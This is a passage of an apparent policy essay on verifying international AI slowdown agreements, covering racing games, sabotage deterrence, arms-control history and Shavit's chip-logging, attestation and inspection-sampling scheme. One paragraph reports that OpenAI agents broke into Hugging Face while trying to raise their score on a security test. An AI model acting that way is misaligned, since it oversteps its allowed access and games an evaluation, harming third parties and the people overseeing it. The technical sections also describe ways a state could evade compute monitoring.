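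Even above the threshold, both sides racing remains stable, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability the state assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint gains 3*d* − 1 if the rival restrains and loses 1 − *d* if the rival races, so it is the better choice when *q* exceeds (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). That minimum is 1/2 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and 1/8 if they catch 80%.

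In the other game, neither state wants to cheat a rival who restrains, since joint restraint is worth 4 and cheating only 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The only obstacle to restraint is fear that the rival will cheat. By the same calculation, restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds (1 − *d*)/(2 + *d*). Without verification, a state must think its rival more likely than not to restrain. The required probability falls to 1/5 at *d* = 0.5 and to 1/14 at *d* = 0.8. Even the leaky regime, with its 30 per cent detection rate, lowers it to about 30 per cent.

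Detection makes cheating less attractive. It also protects an honest state from being left behind, because a state that discovers the cheating early can start racing before it is too late. In the assurance game, this protection matters more. Wagman's title continues "That may not matter", and the arithmetic partly supports this claim: with good verification, states need only a little trust, though they still need some unless detection is certain.

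### When knowing more is dangerous

Both games assume that a state learns only whether its rival has cheated. An inspector who counts chips and reads training records also learns how far the rival has got, and that knowledge can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

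A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than recklessness. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own, in three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

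When no team has any information, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. The cut also adds ε of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* for *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. When every team has full information, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because any more caution would give the runner-up a reason to take risks and overtake.

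The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Set-up | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine, an AI race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Full knowledge of every team's capabilities is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own when the teams are bitter enemies, but it can be safer when enmity is lower and recklessness matters more. Adding teams increases the danger in most cases.

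The teams in the model learn each other's capabilities, and then each does what is best for itself. They have no way to make an agreement, so this result is a weak argument against verification. Armstrong and colleagues say that coordination could let teams move away from the equilibrium, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy "can interfere with trust building" and so make agreement harder. A government that refuses inspection to avoid the curse of information may also lose the chance to end the race by agreement.

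If an agreement collapsed, the parties would go back to racing, now with full knowledge of each other's position. In the two-team case with high enmity, this would raise the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. An agreement that removed the risk entirely while it held would still be worth trying if it had more than a one-in-five chance of holding. If it only cut the risk to 17 per cent, it would need a better than one-in-three chance. These thresholds are fairly low, but the added risk from a collapse is a reason to prefer methods that tell the Verifier little beyond whether the Prover has complied.

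Verification may also reveal little that is new, because the leading developers already know roughly where their rivals stand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. But an inspector might learn things about military projects that no public test reveals.

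### Whether both sides want restraint

The premise that both sides prefer joint restraint is the easiest to doubt, and verification cannot make it true. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks describe the contest with China as zero-sum because they believe whoever first builds something like human-level general AI will use it to win. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both.

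A state that expects to win might also prefer to race. If it values an open race at 3.5 and joint restraint at 3, it would race even if inspectors caught every violation. Some American statements suggest this preference. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, and that America's task is largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still supports slowing down, and he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

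The side that is behind objects to a deal that freezes the present order, because it would make its second place permanent. Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept such a deal, and they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. In terms of the games, this threat makes racing worth less to China. That pressure might bring Beijing to the table, but inspections would only matter afterwards.

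How much a state wants restraint also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose the leading state values joint restraint at 3, a race in which AI stays under control at 3.5, and a race in which it does not at 0. It will then prefer joint restraint if it thinks the chance of losing control in a race is above one in seven. Officials may accept more risk than that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that leaders would tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

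AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports that for years even people who worried about human extinction mostly dismissed proposals to slow AI down. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) addresses people who want a slowdown because of lost jobs rather than catastrophe, and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This evidence shows that the payoffs in the games can change, though it doesn't show what the Chinese or American government would sign. A verification method that is ready when the payoffs change is more useful than one that researchers start on afterwards.

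### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Rivals might be able to restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers already deter one another, because a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it finishes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

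Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that would escalate in steps. Intelligence agencies would first spy on a project, then secretly corrupt its data or degrade its training, then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power supply. Bombing the data centre would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be the last resort. They think a state could not protect itself, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. So the standoff needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not "lengthy treaty negotiations". They sharply criticise voluntary halts, and say that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on.

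Harsher punishment reduces the detection needed to make restraint the better choice. In the game where cheating is tempting, a caught cheat gets 1, because both sides then race. If the rival wrecked the cheat's project and left him with 0, restraint would be the better choice once *d* exceeded 1/4 instead of 1/3. If sabotage left him with −1, the threshold would be 1/5. The threshold never reaches zero, because no one can sabotage a project they have not found.

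Deterrence then depends on how well states can spy. Hendrycks and colleagues say an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no permission to reveal little about what a computer is calculating. Both could be right, since reading a company's messages is easier than finding a secret military project with no careless employees. But companies are trying to fix such flaws, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to protect the weights of the strongest models from terrorists. That protection would also shut out the foreign intelligence agencies that deterrence relies on.

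Mistakes would be more dangerous if states enforced limits by attacking each other's AI projects than if they had a treaty. An inspector who misreads a record can ask for an explanation, but a state that bombs an ordinary data centre in error may start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage is easier to hide because training runs often turn out unpredictably, but for the same reason the victim may not realise it has been punished, and the attacker may not know whether the attack worked.

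Hendrycks and colleagues recognize much of this, and their proposals for keeping the standoff stable include a good deal of verification. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they can tell dangerous projects from services for ordinary customers. They also suggest joint off-switches and AI inspectors that could examine code on site and report only whether the facility is complying. They expect states to have reasons to adopt verification while the standoff lasts, though they do not expect it to last for decades. Hendrycks later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that called for verifiable red lines. Under their proposals, deterrence could replace a treaty for a while, but states would still need to know what their rivals are doing.

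### Companies as the racers

Private companies train most frontier AI models, and much of the pressure they face has nothing to do with national security. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' money, and calls the situation a recipe for the worst outcomes. Amodei agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks Anthropic can counter it with a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence in order to lead by example, and so pushes its rivals to race as well as to adopt good practices.

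In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, and later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, the same game of temptation that rival states face.

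If the race is between companies, their own governments can do much to restrain them through ordinary regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes that companies first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He calls the evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down, and adds that some coordination between companies raises legal difficulties and needs government support. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start at home, with domestic regulation, although the group favours an international deal.

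A country that slows its own AI developers for longer than its lead risks being overtaken by a rival. If American developers are 6–12 months ahead, their government can hold them back for roughly that long before Chinese companies catch up, or somewhat longer if the Chinese companies depend on copying American models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is "nowhere near that long", he and his colleagues think international coordination will probably be necessary. Someone who believes a year of extra safety work would be enough has much less need of a treaty with China, even if they agree that companies are racing.

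### Six weeks alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a training run. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement the same day.

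Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, it said that a pause would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. In November it held back although neither condition had been met. So the fear of being the only one to hold back does not prevent all restraint, at least when the delay is a matter of weeks and the lead is measured in months.

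Lifland estimates that the delay also postponed dangerous capabilities only briefly. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is 2–3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic postponed a training run, but its research continued.

Rules that apply directly to research have larger effects. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report how they use their computing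 power, that an independent auditor verify the reports, and that the share used to make models more capable be capped at 15 per cent. They estimate that this would postpone an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

The year comes from a lasting cap and the three days from a single postponed run. Because the two cases differ in both the kind of measure and the number of companies taking it, the gap between them does not show how much difference acting alone makes. All these figures also come from one group's model of events that have not happened. They still make it implausible that one company's short delay could replace a common rule, which would need verification.

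Outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made the general point to Fortune (2026) in September, when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of decisions by single companies. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle answer the reader's question, but the Chinese government would still have to decide how much to believe an evaluator whom the company had let in.

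## What arms control shows about verification and agreement

In treaties on nuclear tests, missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons, what states could check largely determined what they agreed to limit, but good verification methods did not bring about agreement by themselves. The two superpowers also relied mostly on their own instruments rather than shared ones. This history supports a weaker claim than the Venice statement, which, as Gardels reprinted it, calls the methods that have let rival states make agreements "globally trusted".

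### Bombs and earthquakes

By 1958 the American and Soviet governments were both willing to discuss ending nuclear testing, partly because fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public, but they disagreed about what scientists could contribute. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused a meeting of experts because he considered a ban a political matter. President Eisenhower answered that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. The Soviets took this to mean that the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was already coming, while the Americans wanted them to find out whether a treaty was possible.

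The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, and the experts had measurements from just one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). They hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it sink first at some of them.

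The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, whose author expected it to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

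Within months, American tests in Nevada suggested that the network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

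Any unexplained tremor was a reason to inspect, so the more pessimistic scientists were about identifying tremors, the more inspections seemed necessary. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered three. By early 1963 the gap had narrowed to seven against three, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismograph.

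In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty and agreed on the rest in ten days. The treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no provisions for verification, because the parties assumed that their own instruments would be enough to detect violations. Fallout fell sharply, but testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

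The method that could have policed those tests came just too late. In 1963 seismologists reported that explosions produce unusually weak surface waves, which travel along the ground rather than through the Earth's interior. If an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves measure about 0.8 higher on the logarithmic magnitude scale, which makes them roughly six times larger. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though no one had built the Geneva network.

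A comprehensive ban still took until 1996, and bad measurement was only part of the reason. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration later called Soviet violations "likely". That charge relied on a formula for converting seismic magnitude to explosive force. Seismic waves fade more under Nevada than under the Soviet sites, so a formula fitted to Nevada overestimates explosions elsewhere. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows that, with the right correction, the Soviet tests fall within the scatter expected if none had broken the limit.

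The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped settle the matter, but only after ratification. The United States did not ratify, and the data arrived in 1988, 12 years late. That year the two countries also agreed to measure an explosion at each other's test sites, the project that *Joint Verification Experiment* is named after, and the US Senate approved the treaty in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban had presented ordinary uncertainties as fatal flaws, and that the real obstacle was that several administrations wanted to keep testing.

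Meanwhile, scientists had been preparing for a wider treaty. In 1976, before political talks on a comprehensive ban began, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide seismic network. The group had the basic design by 1978 and tested it with 75 stations in 37 countries in 1984, then with 60 countries from 1995. The network became the seismic part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The system works, although the treaty has never entered into force.

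### Launchers, then inspectors

Disagreement over inspection also affected the missile treaties. Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977) traces the solution to 1965, when some American officials concluded that they could verify limits on missile launchers without entering Soviet territory. Silos are large and fixed, and satellites can photograph them. In 1970 the Soviet Union refused even to consider inspectors, and two years later the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped launchers but not warheads, which satellites cannot count. Each side promised not to hide its missiles from the other's "national technical means", a vague phrase that covered satellites, and not to interfere with them. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* credits intensive research into verification without access to the other side's territory.

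SALT is good evidence for the Venice claim, since a verification method that both sides already had let them make a deal in the middle of the Cold War. The deal also asked fairly little of either side. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, argue that some of the treaties mostly formalized forces the parties would have chosen anyway. For example, both governments had lost faith in missile defences before they agreed to limit them in 1972. Neither side would have gained much by cheating, so both could accept imperfect checks.

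The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including mobile ones that are hard to track by satellite. According to the US government's International Information Programs, the two countries had to destroy 2,692 missiles within three years while the other side's inspectors watched. American teams carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days, and each country stationed monitors permanently at one of the other's missile plants.

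The Soviet Union had refused inspection for most of the four decades before the INF Treaty, and the techniques it accepted under the treaty were mostly simple, such as measuring missiles and watching factory gates. The change was in its relationship with the United States. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts regard the treaty as a result of that change, not its cause.

Later disputes also followed the state of relations. In the early 1980s American intelligence spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the missile-defence treaty because it was not on the edge of the country facing outwards. The Soviet Union defended it for years, then admitted the violation and returned to compliance as relations improved. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, and it repeated the finding every year to 2018 (Congressional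 Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2018). Despite thirty years of experience with inspections, the INF Treaty ended in 2019 with the dispute unresolved, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that the two countries are without such a limit for the first time in decades.

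### Chemical plants and fermenters

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to the "globally trusted" methods of the Venice statement. Many ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas have ordinary industrial uses, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely inspects commercial factories as well as checking military sites. Governments had run trial inspections in their own chemical plants before they finished the treaty. By 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013, but the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine.

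The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can agree to ban a whole class of weapons with no means of checking compliance. They signed it in 1972, when many governments doubted that germs made useful weapons and the United States had already given up its own. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

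Negotiators spent six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the reasons. The technology made these disputes harder to settle, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the site may also hold many legitimate secrets. Chemical companies accepted inspection even though they have secrets too. But an army needs chemical agents by the ton, while a dangerous culture can grow from a few cells, so biological weapons inspectors have much less to look for.

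### Research first or politics first

Dahlman (2013) concludes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that research should start before diplomacy. He chaired the Group of Scientific Experts for many years, and says the group proved that scientists could usefully design and test a verification system without governments committing to negotiate. When test-ban talks opened in 1994, the diplomats already had a working design. Dahlman thinks the group's official status mattered because it encouraged governments to pay for stations and keep sending experts.

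Podvig and Woolf argue that the outcome of the compliance disputes they study depended mainly on whether the parties were still committed to arms control. Technical fixes helped only when leaders wanted a solution. The history of test bans fits this view well. If adequate verification methods had been enough, a comprehensive ban could have followed in the early 1970s, but testing went on until the Cold War had ended.

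The argument for developing verification methods before there is political will for an agreement rests largely on the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently favoured a comprehensive ban but lacked a verification method they trusted, and the chance did not return for a generation. However, Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved such a treaty even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, so better seismographs might not have led to a comprehensive ban that year.

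The treaties of 1963 and 1972 limited what each side could observe. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, which were visible from abroad, but not tests underground, which were not visible. In 1972 the negotiators counted launchers, which were also visible. Politics decided whether there would be a treaty, but the available verification methods strongly influenced what it covered. In this limited sense, the Venice signatories are right that verification has "allowed" agreements.

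Disputes in the Geneva negotiations also led the US government to spend more on research. Its spending on basic seismology rose from about $0.7 million a year before 1960 to about $18 million a year after the disputes. The increase paid for a network of some 125 standard seismic stations around the world. Much of what Dahlman's group later used came from this spending.

Research can also make agreement harder, because the people who study detection also study evasion. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, had to help present the cavity theory to the Soviet delegation in 1959, and recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by it. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. The theory was sound, but American engineers who later tried to prepare a cavity for a trial spent years and millions of dollars without starting construction. Daley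 expects the same argument over AI, because someone will always be able to describe a conceivable way to hide a training run, and opponents of a treaty can treat each one as proof that verification is impossible. He proposes that trusted panels test such claims against scenarios agreed beforehand and publish how uncertain the results are.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Baker (2023), who later led the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, made an early and fairly hopeful case for comparing AI agreements with nuclear arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, and that these systems had caught the few serious attempts at cheating that came to light. However, this record leaves out any cheating that went undetected. Weaker systems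 did fail. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite their inspections. Governments then gave the agency much wider powers.

Baker limits his comparison to training on thousands of specialised chips, where it is strongest because large data centres, like missile silos, are expensive, physical and hard to hide. He expects the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, and thinks preparation could reduce each to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. Nuclear inspection also grew in stages, from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a country, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones. He therefore recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a deliberately incomplete system that governments could complete quickly "if and when the political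 will arises". This advice is useful whether research or politics has to come first.

The comparison weakens once training is over. Model weights are easy to copy, so inspectors cannot confirm their destruction by watching it, as INF inspectors did with missiles. For verification, a large training run resembles a chemical plant, while the finished weights are closer to a frozen biological culture, which is also easy to copy.

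Nuclear inspectors could also measure what the rules covered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method can reveal a harmful outcome from AI in advance. This problem is much smaller for a cap on computing, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

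Civilian use complicates verification, as it already did in the chemical industry. Daley places AI computing between missile silos and fermenters in ease of verification, because a training cluster is easy to see but may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency at the same time. Inspectors who check one use could learn about the other. Daley worries more about the strategic setting. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other, so neither would gain much from a few more missiles. A country that expected a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race would have no similar reason to stop.

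SALT, INF and New START were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and China did not join the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States and China therefore have no history of counting each other's missiles to build on, but Shih and colleagues look for lessons in other kinds of cooperation.

Speed is perhaps the greatest difference between arms control and AI. The checks in the 1972 agreements drew on experience from the late 1960s and applied to weapons from the middle of that decade, which was acceptable because missiles changed slowly. A similar delay in AI would produce rules for models no longer in use. The Group of Scientific Experts took 20 years, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in short cycles and revise its methods in each one. He suggests that it could start with parallel national tests or unofficial exercises, which could begin before the United States and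 China agreed on a treaty.

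## Checking how much computing a state uses to train AI

In 1972, arms negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph them. In AI, the closest equivalent is computing power. Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms and hide them on a small drive, but chips are physical objects, and a large training run uses thousands of them for weeks. Only a few companies design chips suited to the largest runs, and even fewer can manufacture them, so inspectors could start counting chips at the factory.

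Busy chips also use a lot of electricity. Breaking the cap of 10²⁶ operations from the earlier example takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes. A developer who spread the run over a year would need only 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, but would give inspectors four times as long to find the site.

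An inspector has to count the chips and also learn something about what their owner did with them, because a useful model and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if they run for longer and in a different arrangement, material for a bomb.

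### Snapshots and transcripts

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed the scheme that much later work starts from. The scheme has one part for the chip, one for the data centre and one for the supply chain.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards, and each chip holds and updates one. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its low-level control software) would pause the chip at random moments and copy the current shard to the owner's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the shard, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any number in the shard changes. It would keep the hash on the chip, or sign it and send it to a server the Verifier trusts. The Verifier would hold only the hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the model. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when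 the next snapshot was due could load false weights just before it.

The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the shard of weights that matches it and a transcript that leads to that shard. A false transcript would be hard to invent, because the data and settings almost completely determine the millions or billions of numbers in a shard. The Verifier could use a true transcript to work out how many operations the run used, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

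Checking the transcripts is the hardest technical step. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, the results would not match exactly, and no company wants to give a rival state its data. Shavit proposes that the Prover and Verifier test a transcript jointly and securely, using a variant of "proof of learning", a family of methods for showing that someone did the training they describe. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed one part of this as an open problem, namely how to catch code and data that a cheat has designed to pass when the Verifier re-runs only part of a job.

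A larger gap in the scheme is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way to tell these jobs apart from training. Until someone finds one, owners will have to exempt some of their chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that a state lets the Verifier monitor, although the Verifier could press the state to add more over time.

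### How a chip vouches for itself

The snapshots are worthless if the owner has replaced the logging firmware with a version that logs nothing. Attestation is meant to rule this out. It is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it has run, and a typical exchange goes as follows:

1. In the factory, the maker stores a secret key inside the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but not forge it.
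2. When the chip starts, code fixed in the hardware checks that the maker has signed the firmware, and refuses to load it otherwise. The chip records a hash of the firmware it loaded.
3. The Verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip replies with a signed report containing that number, the hash of its firmware, and the hashes of any weights it has logged.
5. The Verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the firmware hash against a list of approved versions, and the random number against the one it sent. A match on the last point rules out a recording of an old, innocent report.

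Much of the technology for these checks already exists. Baker and colleagues say some on-chip security features are common because they protect customers' data, and Shavit points out that Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The same technique could be used to sign the result of a safety test.

A state has ways around attestation that an ordinary customer lacks. It could load old firmware that the maker signed before logging existed, so Shavit wants chips that cannot return to earlier versions. It could install the logging firmware just before an inspection, so the chip would have to attest well before the inspection. A skilled attacker with unlimited physical access, which an owner always has, can defeat the protections altogether. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially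 if it sits in packaging that shows tampering.

The chipmaker could also take part in the deception. If a company and its government agreed on a hidden flaw that switched off logging, the reports would be false even though every signature was valid. This risk matters much more between states than between a regulator and a local company. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips and comparing their layout with the published design, which they also list as a problem for research.

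### How many chips to inspect

Because remote reports are open to these attacks, inspectors have to physically examine some chips. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector confirms a chip's serial number, which shows that the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the logged hashes and looks for tampering. Owners who don't want foreigners in their data centres could remove the storage from their servers and ship the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

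Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's declared chips are in a forbidden training run, say 32,000 out of 3.2 million. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing the run, so the chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips in the run and hardly at all on the total, so the method works even for a country with millions of chips. If inspectors recognise a chip from the run only half the time, they need about 600 checks for the same chance of detection.

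Shavit's own calculation adds the time dimension. He assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that a guilty chip logs nothing in a month, and he wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Write *C* for the number of chips an owner has and *D* for the size of the forbidden run in chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they work. His formula then comes to roughly

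inspections per year ≈ 885 × *C* / *D*.

Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a cheat, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that it improves the odds of escaping by less than 5 per cent. For an owner with 10 million chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 6,000 inspections a year. Catching one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that used about 400 times less computing, takes 2.4 million. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit don't show a violation.

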